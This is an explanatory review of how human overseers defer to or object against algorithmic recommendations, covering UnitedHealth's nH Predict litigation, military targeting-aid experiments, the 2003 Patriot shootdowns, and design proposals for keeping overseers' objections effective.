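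The case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder, shows how a prediction could influence a physician's decision. Ross and Herman report, in a story reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, that nH Predict estimated a stay of 16.6 days and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. Two days before the denial, a NaviHealth medical director had cited the estimate in arguing that she no longer qualified. Walter couldn't dress herself or get to the bathroom without help, and a federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". The physician might have reached the same conclusion without the estimate, but citing it suggests that it had some influence.

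### The company's answer

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) goes further than the company's reply to STAT. It states that UnitedHealth's physicians don't rely on nH Predict when they deny coverage. Care coordinators, the company's name for the case managers, may approve a longer stay but not refuse one. If they can't establish that the stay is necessary, they refer it to a physician. The company has about 1,500 coordinators reviewing continued stays and about 122 physicians.

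This is hard to reconcile with the staff's accounts. Coordinators who could approve longer stays themselves would not have needed to ask, so nobody could have refused them. Perhaps some extensions needed consent in practice, or perhaps coordinators could approve them but referred cases upwards because approving too many would have put them over the target. In the second case, they would have been free on paper to override the system but would have had a strong reason not to.

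KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* reports that patients and care providers in several states noticed that coverage often ended on the date the tool had predicted. The timing of reviews could explain part of this. According to the company, coordinators use nH Predict to help choose when to review a patient. A stay is most likely to end when someone reviews it, so denials would cluster around the predicted date even if every physician ignored the prediction. An investigator could test this by looking at patients whose review happened to fall several days early or late. If their coverage still ended on the predicted date, the prediction was affecting more than the timing of reviews.

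### What the lawsuit may reveal

Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed two contract claims to continue. Those two depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims.

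Much of the publicity concerns an alleged 90% error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, traces the figure to the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Those who appealed probably had stronger cases than most, so the figure can't be applied to denials nobody contested.

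In its *Order* (2026) of 9 March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota told UnitedHealth to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and physicians who make recommendations about care after hospital. The court rejected UnitedHealth's argument that coordinators' performance targets were irrelevant because coordinators don't deny care. This is the most useful development for the question of staff objections because the documents could show how many people the company punished for missing the target, which former employees' recollections cannot.

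The order also cites a Senate report finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. UnitedHealth objects that the Senate investigation covered other tools too. Because the company adopted a new contractor and a new algorithm at the same time, the increase alone isn't enough to determine which one caused it.

No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth broke its promise. In August 2026 the families opposed the company's request to add a new defence more than a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). They have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent other patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (Elkins, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

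### Where objections go, and who is missing

The families brought the lawsuit. NaviHealth employees who had lost arguments inside the company went to journalists instead. STAT's entry for the Online Journalism Awards credits employees' tips for a story about secret rules that kept some patients, including people with cognitive impairment, from getting any rehabilitation. Nurses at UC Davis had a union contract that let them force a discussion, but none of the accounts of NaviHealth's staff, Virginia's officers or Allegheny's screeners describes an objection made through a union.

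Refusing overrides can therefore lead to both silence and protest in the same workplace. At NaviHealth, some staff stopped asking for extensions while others leaked documents. Staff seem most likely to use workarounds when they control the inputs, as Virginia's officers do. Allegheny's screeners don't calculate the score, and NaviHealth's coordinators had a target for the actual length of stay, so adjusting a form would have helped them less. This explanation is tentative because most of the evidence comes from interviews and leaked messages, and people may not admit to a workaround that could get them fired.

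Officers who had quit over the tool are also largely missing, because Riley approached agencies and interviewed people working in the system. Such departures could make a workforce seem to grow more obedient even if nobody in it has changed. For example, if five of ten screeners object to 30% of scores and the other five object to 10%, the average is 20%. If three of the frequent objectors resign and their replacements object to 10%, the average falls to 14%.

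STAT's sources, like the nurses who spoke to reporters, probably overrepresent people who objected. UnitedHealth's personnel files may not correct this. A company official told the court that when an employee leaves, the files generally record the reason only in broad terms such as "voluntary" or "involuntary", and don't include managers' notes. Such records would not distinguish someone who resigned because objecting had become pointless from someone who resigned to move house.

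STAT (2023) reported in December that UnitedHealth managers had told frontline reviewers in early November to stop following the internal restrictions and use more of their own discretion. The instruction came after STAT's earlier stories and as federal audits approached. Comparing the same reviewers' decisions before and after it would show whether they went back to arguing for patients once the company let them, or had lost the habit.

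## Soldiers and targeting aids

Some NaviHealth staff took their objections to reporters after the company refused their requests, but the operator of a missile battery has only moments to object, and nobody can undo the shot. Some military targeting aids recommend a target or a decision and wait for a person to act, while others fire by themselves unless a person stops them. Experiments cover the first kind, and participants always have the final say. The evidence on the second kind comes mainly from two accidents in 2003 with Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. None of this research follows soldiers after a machine, or a superior who sided with one, has overruled them.

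### A robot that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone war with 135 participants at a university and 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images of possible targets for 0.65 seconds each. Half carried an enemy symbol and half a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile.

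The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. They didn't know that it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

| | University | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
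| Went against their first answer in deciding whether to fire, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The university figures imply that participants gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones when the robot disagreed. They could therefore tell to some extent when the robot was wrong (d′ of about 0.5). But the same calculation for the online group suggests that people gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. That contradicts the paper's statistical model, so the d′ estimate is not very reliable.

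Giving way was reasonable for someone who thought the robot was better at the task. Online participants rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Nobody told them who had been right, so their only clue was how often the robot disagreed with them. If someone is right in 72% of rounds, a perfect robot would disagree with them in the other 28%, or three or four out of 12. This robot disagreed in half the rounds, as one that was guessing would. But few people would work that out during the task, and 12 rounds are too few to be sure.

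Even people who held out lost confidence in their answer when the robot disagreed, by 8 to 9 points out of 100, whereas agreement raised confidence by 16. If that loss carried over to later rounds, people might object less. Because the timing of the robot's disagreements was random, Holbrook and colleagues could check whether participants who met more of them early on held out less often later. That would show the effect of being contradicted repeatedly, but not of being overruled.

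Participants were less willing to abandon a first answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy". The robot could therefore talk people out of an attack more easily than into one, although it still often talked them into attacking.

These results don't show that soldiers would defer to an AI as often. The participants were students and members of the public, and Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend to model real targeting procedures. The task also depended on a fleeting memory that participants could not check. A drone operator who can watch the video again has better grounds for disagreeing with the AI.

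### Cadets who could check the answer

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave people a task in which they could check what they saw against a guide. They tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. The people in the comparison group were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

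Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For only the rounds in which it was wrong, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

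Military training may explain the gap, but the study can't establish that. The cadets knew more about AI, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. They were also better at recognising the aircraft, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%, which is close to guessing. Practice scores did not statistically account for the gap, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

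The cadets also paid more attention to evidence about the adviser. They switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described it as extensively tested, whereas the description made almost no difference to the public. Overseers should respond as the cadets did, because a well-tested system is more likely to be right when it disagrees with them. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no clear difference to either group.

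Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of rounds, and far more often than they accepted wrong advice. These figures seem to include people who already agreed with the AI and so had no reason to switch, which means they may not show that soldiers object too much. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 524 rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516 rounds, so it can't have left out the many in which the cadet and the AI agreed.

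About half of the recommendations were correct, so if cadets had turned down correct advice in 44% of all rounds, they would have rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, which is unlikely. The finding about wrong advice doesn't have this problem, because only cadets who started with the right answer could switch to the wrong one.

### How responsible cadets felt

Three studies from Belgium's Royal Military Academy examined whether AI support changes how much people feel a decision is theirs. The first, *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), was a pilot with 31 cadets. The cadets looked at a grid representing a radar display and decided whether to attack an enemy. If they held fire, the enemy would kill five allies, but an attack might kill 10, 20 or 30 allies close to the target.

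Cadets completed the task with three levels of support. At the lowest, they could highlight the area at risk. At the next, a scale also showed the risk to allies. At the highest, the system recommended whichever choice would result in fewer allied deaths on average. With 20 allies near the target and a 20% chance of killing them, an attack would kill four allies on average, so the system recommended attacking. With 30 allies at the same risk, the average was six, and the system recommended not attacking.

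The pilot measured sense of agency in two ways. After each decision, cadets heard a tone and estimated the delay between their keypress and the tone. The true delay was 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 seconds. Shorter estimates suggest a stronger sense of agency. At the end of each block of trials, cadets also rated their responsibility for their decisions from −100 to 100.

Average responsibility fell from 84 with the least support to 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. The time estimates showed no clear change. One possible reason is that cadets felt physically in control of the keypress but believed that the system shared responsibility for the choice behind it.

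Cadets' decisions changed much less than their ratings. They chose the option with the lower expected losses 94% of the time when they had the least support and 96% of the time when they got a recommendation, a difference that could be due to chance. Their sense of responsibility fell without any sign that they took less care. But the recommendations always followed the rule for minimising losses, so the pilot study did not test whether cadets who felt less responsible would fail to notice bad advice.

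*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) addresses the larger follow-up question of whether the AI's own behaviour matters. Cadets played drone operators with no AI, an aggressive AI or a conservative one. When an attack risked collateral damage, the AI's input influenced their decisions. Cadets reported feeling less responsible with either AI than with none, so the drop did not depend on the AI pushing them to attack.

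The time estimates, however, indicated a stronger sense of agency in morally difficult situations in the 2025 study but a weaker one in the pilot, where cadets judged the delay to be about 28 milliseconds longer in such situations. Until researchers explain the difference, the timing measure is a poor basis for designing a targeting aid.

A third study, *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), added time pressure by giving 36 cadets and officers either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with and without AI advice. On the same scale from −100 to 100, average responsibility was 75 without AI and 69 with it. It was 73 when participants had 15 seconds and 71 when they had 4. Both differences were statistically significant but small. The researchers had expected people in a hurry to rely more on the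 AI, but they report no effect of time pressure or AI on how often participants attacked.

Reported responsibility fell with AI support in all three studies, even though participants could always reject the AI's advice. Among the civilians who oversaw a delivery drone, it fell clearly only when the AI left them a single action. Participants in the military studies compared their own decisions with and without support, which may make smaller changes visible but may also lead people to report the change they think the researchers expect.

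### Advice that changed sides

Most experiments give people a few minutes to get used to an AI. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work in a simulated command centre for three months, with an adviser to help with tasks such as checking targets. They randomly assigned 41 cadets to a talking robot and 21 to a human.

At the end, cadets faced a wartime dilemma with five options. These ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, which would kill about six million people, to sacrificing the civilians to save the soldiers, which would kill about four million. After the cadets chose, their adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, and they answered again. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and the cadets gave a final answer.

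Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer in response to the first recommendation. Of those 30, 28 changed it again in response to the second, and 16 ended up back at their original answer. Tossell and colleagues describe the other 14 as having made a lasting change. But only one of the 62 finished more willing to sacrifice civilians than at the start, so at least 13 of the 14 had moved past their original answer and become more protective of civilians. The first recommendation therefore had almost no lasting effect in the direction it pushed the cadets.

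Why they changed back is less clear. The second recommendation may have persuaded them, or they may have had second thoughts about sacrificing civilians and taken the chance to change their answer. Every cadet received the advice in the same order, and no group answered three times without advice. Reversing the order for half of the cadets would help separate the two explanations.

Cadets changed their choices about as often for the robot (49%) as for the human (48%), but the human group was so small that the data are compatible with a true difference of 25 percentage points. The cadets' explanations differed more than their choices. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", while another called the human adviser an idiot. Cadets said they were simply following the adviser in no more than 8% of explanations at either stage.

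About half the cadets rejected the first recommendation, often because they thought soldiers had accepted the risk of dying and civilians had not. They could still disagree with the adviser after working with it for three months. Disagreeing had no negative consequences for them, since the adviser did not insist, no officer intervened and their answer stood.

### Two Patriot shootdowns

In real operations, soldiers may have to disagree with a machine that is already acting. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the Patriot missile system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it needs an operator's authorisation to fire. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement, so doing nothing means consenting to the shot. The operator can still destroy the missile in flight.

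Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. According to SpaceNews, a missile destroyed a British Tornado in March and killed both crew members. The following week, another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, helped the Army investigate what had gone wrong. He traces part of the problem to the logic of automatic mode, which came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft don't fly. Over Iraq, Patriot faced nine enemy missiles amid about 41,000 coalition flights, a ratio that the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, put at roughly 4,000 flights per missile. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft also performed very poorly.

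Patriot's software mistook the Tornado for a missile that homes in on radar, and the crew fired in self-defence. Afterwards, commanders ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby, so the software could still choose a target but couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. According to Hawley, the commanders seem to have wanted a second check before each shot.

This arrangement failed in the second accident. Radar interference made the software report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, in charge at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to ready their launchers. The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the ballistic missile but found the F/A-18 instead.

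Nobody had decided to shoot. Commanders had replaced a veto with a form of consent that someone could give by accident. A clear button to approve or refuse the shot might have prevented this, but it would not have revealed that the target was false.

### Why stopping more shots was not enough

Patriot units fired in 11 engagements, nine against enemy missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the missile interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. A crew that always let the software fire would have been right nine times out of 11, while one that always stopped it would have saved both aircraft but let all nine missiles through.

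The crews needed to get better at telling false targets from real ones, since just objecting more readily could have led to deaths on the ground. These counts omit any false targets that crews recognised before firing, so they don't show how well crews usually performed.

The opposite mistake happened in 1988, when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that information under extreme stress.

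Patriot crews had little preparation for making such distinctions. The Defense Science Board found that the system's protocol was largely automatic and that the Army trained operators to trust the software. Hawley reports that after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used less experienced crews and gave them less training. The Army's inquiry criticised the training for rewarding routine drills over critical thinking.

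The work also made it hard to stay vigilant. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators who have spent hours watching a system work correctly must suddenly understand an unusual situation and decide whether to intervene. Hawley concludes that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

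All this is evidence of automation bias, which the Army's training had encouraged before the first shot. Neither Hawley nor the Defense Science Board describes a crew member who tried to stop either shot and failed, so their accounts don't show that crews had stopped objecting because someone had overruled them.

The Army's board of inquiry did recommend a reprimand for the tactical director in the second accident for failing to object, saying there had been enough evidence to justify destroying the missile after launch. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had taught them to do. Unlike Kentucky's judges, who were partly protected from blame when they followed a recommendation, the tactical director got no protection from letting the machine fire. A reprimand might encourage other officers to intervene sooner, but they could expect at least as much blame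 for stopping a shot at a real missile.

Hawley's own experience is the closest example in these accounts of an institution setting aside an objection. In 1992, in several conversations with the people who developed Patriot's systems and training, he argued against relying on automatic mode. He also wrote a paper setting out the risks. He failed to persuade them and moved on to other projects. When the Army investigated the shootdowns 12 years later, he gave its senior investigator the same paper. Being ignored had not changed his mind, but he was a researcher whom the Army had now asked for advice, and an operator who has to interrupt a superior is in a very different position.

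### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask, so Hawley thinks the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. No Patriot unit fired again during the campaign, but no more ballistic missiles came either. We can't tell from this whether crews had become more willing to question the software. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

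The Army also added a feature called Weapon Safe (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When it is on, operators must explicitly consent to each engagement. It serves the same purpose as putting launchers on standby, without the risk that an order to ready them will fire a missile.

Weapon Safe reverses the effect of doing nothing. It blocks the launch until the operator consents, so a distracted operator prevents a shot at a false target that automatic mode would have allowed. That protects friendly aircraft but exposes people on the ground if the missile is real. An operator who trusts the software completely can still consent to every shot, just as clinicians can click through every drug alert. The feature therefore gives operators a better opportunity to object but doesn't help them judge when they should.

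Training improved less than the equipment. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 and began teaching operators to question how the system had classified a target. Hawley says the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system could be wrong. But the courses did not get much longer, and the Army kept moving people to other jobs before they were fully proficient.

Hawley's team had also demonstrated with an operational unit that crews could practise difficult cases under expert instructors. As a result, units gained access to more training equipment, but according to Armed Forces Journal, the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important than the equipment. In 2017 Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

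### Seconds per target in Gaza

People can have little time to object to an AI system's choice of target even when the system doesn't fire by itself. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that some had spent about 20 seconds checking each person an AI system called Lavender had marked as a target in Gaza. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to verify independently that each target met the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

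Kahn and colleagues think the reports that checks lasted seconds were probably wrong. They cite later reporting in the Washington Post and argue that the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders required before a strike. If so, giving an analyst more time would not have solved the problem. An analyst might doubt that a man was a militant and still have no grounds to object, because the evidence met the commander's standard.

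These accounts differ on how long people spent checking and who set the standard. They don't establish what happened to analysts who rejected a target, or whether those analysts rejected fewer targets afterwards. Records of each proposed target, the analyst's decision and any reversal by a superior could show this, if the military kept them and let an independent investigator see them.

Pressure to shorten checks is likely to grow. In the American war against Iran in 2026, according to Kahn and colleagues, commanders used a targeting system called Maven to get information in minutes that had previously taken hours or days. Some of the time saved comes from faster searching and sorting of data, which need not weaken oversight. But commanders may also shorten the time people have to question the result.

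### Whether soldiers defer to the machine or to the order

A soldier who rejects a machine's recommendation may also be disobeying someone. The advice can come with an order, as part of a procedure that a superior expects everyone to follow, or from a headquarters that has more information. To prevent the launch in the second Patriot accident, a battery operator would have had to realise that making the launchers ready would fire them, and then question the tactical director's order. The software, the training and the chain of command all encouraged the same action, so an accident report can't show how much each contributed.

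The experiments offer only indirect evidence. In Holbrook and colleagues' study, participants deferred to the robot more often if they thought it was intelligent, which suggests they were responding to its apparent competence. But the robot had no authority over them, so the study can't show what authority would have added. The West Point cadets treated AI and human analysts about the same, and Tossell's cadets changed their minds about as often for a robot as for a human, but in neither study was the adviser a superior giving an order.

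*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* did vary rank. Its 32 participants, recruited through Facebook, guided simulated aircraft to safety and could accept or reject an AI teammate's routes. According to the title, people trusted the teammate more when it had a low rank and seemed human. If the result applies to soldiers, giving a targeting aid the voice of a senior officer might make them trust it less. But a machine with a rank is a weak substitute for a real officer, who can punish disobedience.

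None of these studies separates the influence of the machine from that of rank and orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures can require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, in which case the resulting errors would come from the organisation rather than the individual's automation bias. They suggest testing this in laboratory experiments with teams.

An experiment in a military simulator could separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a superior's order. Crews could receive identical recommendations, some of them wrong, from either an AI or a human analyst. For half of the crews in each group, a superior officer would also tell them to follow the recommendation. If crews objected less only when the officer had given that order, the order would explain the difference. If they objected less to the AI than to the analyst, with or without an order,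 the AI would have its own effect.

The officer could also refuse some objections at random, as in the three-stage experiment described earlier, to test whether being overruled made crews object less. The organizers would have to tell crews afterwards which refusals were random, so that nobody returned to a real battery believing that a sound objection had been a mistake.

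## Designing a role in which people keep objecting

Employers who put people in charge of AI systems already decide, without waiting for experiments like that one, when overseers see the system's output, who may refuse an override and what happens to the records. Researchers have tested some of these choices, but mostly on people who weren't overruled, so the case for using them with people who are is largely inference.

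### Recording a judgment first

Overseers who write down their judgment before seeing the machine's answer can't unknowingly copy it. Their judgment also stays on record if a supervisor later refuses their override, so the employer can still find out who was right.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an early test of this idea with 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements, some of which were wrong. Two groups saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Before seeing the suggestion, a third group had to give their own answer, a fourth had to wait 30 seconds, and a fifth had to click a button.

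People accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions with these obstacles in place, but they still accepted some. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this most, and the obstacles helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't.

Deciding first has costs besides time and irritation. People can grow attached to an answer they have already given. Almog's participants, for example, kept their own worse answers when someone would see them switch to the AI's. And the more reliable the AI is, the less often the delay helps people catch a mistake. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment always gave the final answer, so we can't tell from it whether people whose supervisors keep refusing to let them override the AI would still bother to record an honest first judgment.

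### Reviewing overrides after they take effect

When a supervisor has to approve an override, as on Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline, the objection has no effect if the supervisor refuses. If the override takes effect at once and the supervisor reviews it later, every objection changes something, so overseers have less reason to think objecting is futile. Blocking people in advance can also cause harm, as it did when the near hard stop delayed urgent drugs.

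Later review can still discourage people from objecting if the reviewer counts overrides instead of judging them, as Virginia does with its 15% limit on pretrial officers' overrides. Virginia's limit is the closest real example of the arrangement, but it doesn't show how officers would respond after a refusal, because Riley describes no supervisor who could refuse an override.

Reviewing decisions afterwards also makes sense only if someone can still correct them. A hotline supervisor can reopen a report that a screener closed by mistake, though a child may come to harm in the meantime. A Patriot crew that wrongly stops a shot at a real missile may not be able to correct the mistake before the missile hits.

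### Settling disputes without labels

Someone settling a dispute between an overseer and an AI may side with the AI simply because it is an AI. Education experts accepted harsh marks more readily when they believed an AI had given them, and evaluators penalised workers for overriding an AI even when the workers had made the better decision. A reviewer who sees the two opinions unlabelled and in the same format has to weigh the reasons, and can't avoid blame by choosing the AI's. An overseer who loses would also know that a colleague had found the other case stronger, which may be less discouraging than being overruled by an AI.

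Hiding the labels may help little in some jobs, since West Point cadets treated advice from an AI and from a human analyst about the same. It also withholds useful information. If the machine is right in 95% of such disputes, a reviewer should know which opinion came from it. The reviewer could record a decision without the labels, then look at them and explain any change.

The main drawback is that someone has to write both opinions in the same form, because a reviewer would otherwise recognise a risk score by its decimals. The experiments on marks and overrides tested how labels affect the person judging, not whether overseers who lose an unlabelled dispute object more readily the next time.

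### Telling overseers who was right

Overseers can't improve if nobody tells them which of their objections were justified, but feedback on objections alone would mislead them. The overseer in the opening example objected to 60 wrong outputs and 90 right ones. They would learn that they had been mistaken 90 times out of 150, but not that they had let 40 errors through. They would naturally respond by objecting less, even where missed errors do far more harm than needless objections. The employer therefore needs to check a sample of accepted outputs too, and report those results along with the results for objections.

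Even complete feedback may improve people's judgment only slowly. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with help from an AI's estimate. Participants saw the correct answer after each of 30 statements. Still, 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true.

Baseball umpires are the closest example of overruled people who get this kind of feedback, and there was no clear sign that corrections in one game changed their calls in the next. An employer would also have to pay someone to establish the right answer, which is sometimes impossible. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, for example, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released.

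### Paperwork and discipline

Objecting usually takes more effort than agreeing. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show with a simple model why this matters even for a perfectly rational overseer. Let P_AI be the chance that the AI is right and P_H the chance that the person would be right working alone. A correct decision earns the person γ, a wrong one costs β, and working the case out takes effort worth λ. The person does best by accepting the AI's answer whenever

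$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma + \beta}.$$

Suppose being right rather than wrong is worth 20 minutes of an overseer's time, and disagreeing takes two minutes longer than agreeing. The last term is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.10, so the overseer will accept the AI's answer unless their chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than 10 percentage points. If disagreeing also requires a form that takes another four minutes, that margin rises to 30 points.

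Requiring the same paperwork for agreement as for objection would remove the difference between them, but it would take a lot of staff time. In the health system where pop-ups interrupted staff 53,106 times a month, an extra ten seconds for each would add up to about 148 hours a month. A hospital could instead ask for a reason after a random 5% of decisions, whether staff agreed or objected. It's uncertain how much this would help. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason only when they departed from the recommendation, and they still did so in most cases, but a few words were enough and nobody had overruled them.

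Overseers may also be less willing to object if their employer can use records of their overrides to rank or dismiss them. An employer can instead send the records to a quality team that has no say over pay or promotion, and the proposed federal Right to Override Act would limit the sharing of such data. These limits would also make it harder for managers to spot careless overseers.

Tennis officials changed how they made calls when Hawk-Eye could overrule them, even though the men's tour reportedly left its figures out of their assessments. Keeping the figures out of assessments therefore doesn't seem to have been enough to stop the reversals from influencing officials. The shift might have been larger if the figures had counted, but there was no second tour for comparison.

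### Paying for independent judgment

The model suggests another remedy, which is to pay people for working a case out themselves and getting it right. A bonus of θ changes the rule for accepting the AI's answer to

$$P_{AI} \ge P_H + \frac{\theta P_H - \lambda}{\gamma + \beta}.$$

A bonus of λ ÷ P_H cancels the pull towards agreement. A larger bonus would push people to work alone even when the AI is the better judge.

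Holstein and colleagues tested two bonuses on 180 Americans, who had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or worked one out themselves. One group could earn a bonus on every image, and another could earn one only on images where the AI was unsure. Maximum earnings were the same in all three groups.

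| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Bonus for reaching it independently | – | 3p | 6p |
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Right answers, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

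Both bonuses clearly made people less willing to accept the AI's answer outright. The evidence that the targeted bonus improved their answers is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports a standardised difference of 0.25 with p < 0.001 for the gain in the last row, but with two groups of 60 people, a difference of that size gives a p-value of about 0.17. The paper's test statistics would require thousands of participants per group, perhaps because the analysis counted statistical weights as participants.

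The bonus on every image also encouraged people to game it. Some chose to work out the answer but then entered the AI's, and several said they did this for the money. The targeted bonus gave people fewer chances to do this, but participants found the work more demanding and completed fewer images.

These payments rewarded independent correct answers, including those that matched the AI's. An employer who wanted to reward correct objections would also need to charge for mistaken ones, or overseers would gain by objecting to everything. Suppose a correct objection earns b and a mistaken one costs f. Overseers then gain on average by objecting when the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds f ÷ (b + f). If a missed error does four times as much harm as a mistaken objection, b should be four times f, which puts the threshold at 20%.

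Nobody overruled the participants in Holstein and colleagues' study. A workplace that refuses some overrides would have to base the overseer's bonus on whether the overseer was right, not on whether the objection succeeded. Otherwise the overseer would also lose money each time a correct override was refused.

### Choosing the cases that need a person

An overseer who checks thousands of sound outputs gets little practice at useful disagreement. Agarwal and colleagues propose a way to choose which cases people should see. Their method requires the AI's estimates to be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the statements it rates as 70% likely to be true are true.

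If the AI's estimate is x, following the AI gives the right answer with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Call the share of cases that people get right after seeing the estimate V(x). The designer measures V(x) at different values of x, then gives people the cases where

$$V(x) > \max\{x,\, 1-x\}.$$

In the first experiment, people were right 62% of the time when the AI's estimate was 50%, where following it would be no better than tossing a coin. When the AI was confident, people did worse than they would have by copying it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore calculated that the AI should decide alone when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%. They used the first experiment to predict how accurate different arrangements would be, then tested the predictions on new participants.

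| Who decides | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, so people added 1.6 percentage points when they handled only the uncertain cases. Showing them the AI's estimate on those cases added almost nothing. Using a formula to combine people's own estimates with the AI's would also have helped little, reaching 75.3%.

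People lost accuracy on the confident cases mainly because they overrated their own information. This is the opposite of the mistake that Buçinca and colleagues were trying to prevent, and more objections would have made the results worse. An employer should therefore find out whether its overseers object too often or too rarely before trying to make them object more.

Under this method, nobody can object to the AI's confident mistakes, and average accuracy doesn't show this problem. If the AI decides 1,000 cases at 90% confidence, about 100 of those decisions will be wrong and nobody will see them. The method also assumes that V(x) stays the same when the arrangement changes. If being overruled makes people less willing to contradict the AI, measurements taken beforehand will overstate what people add. The experiments didn't test this, because participants made their own decisions throughout.

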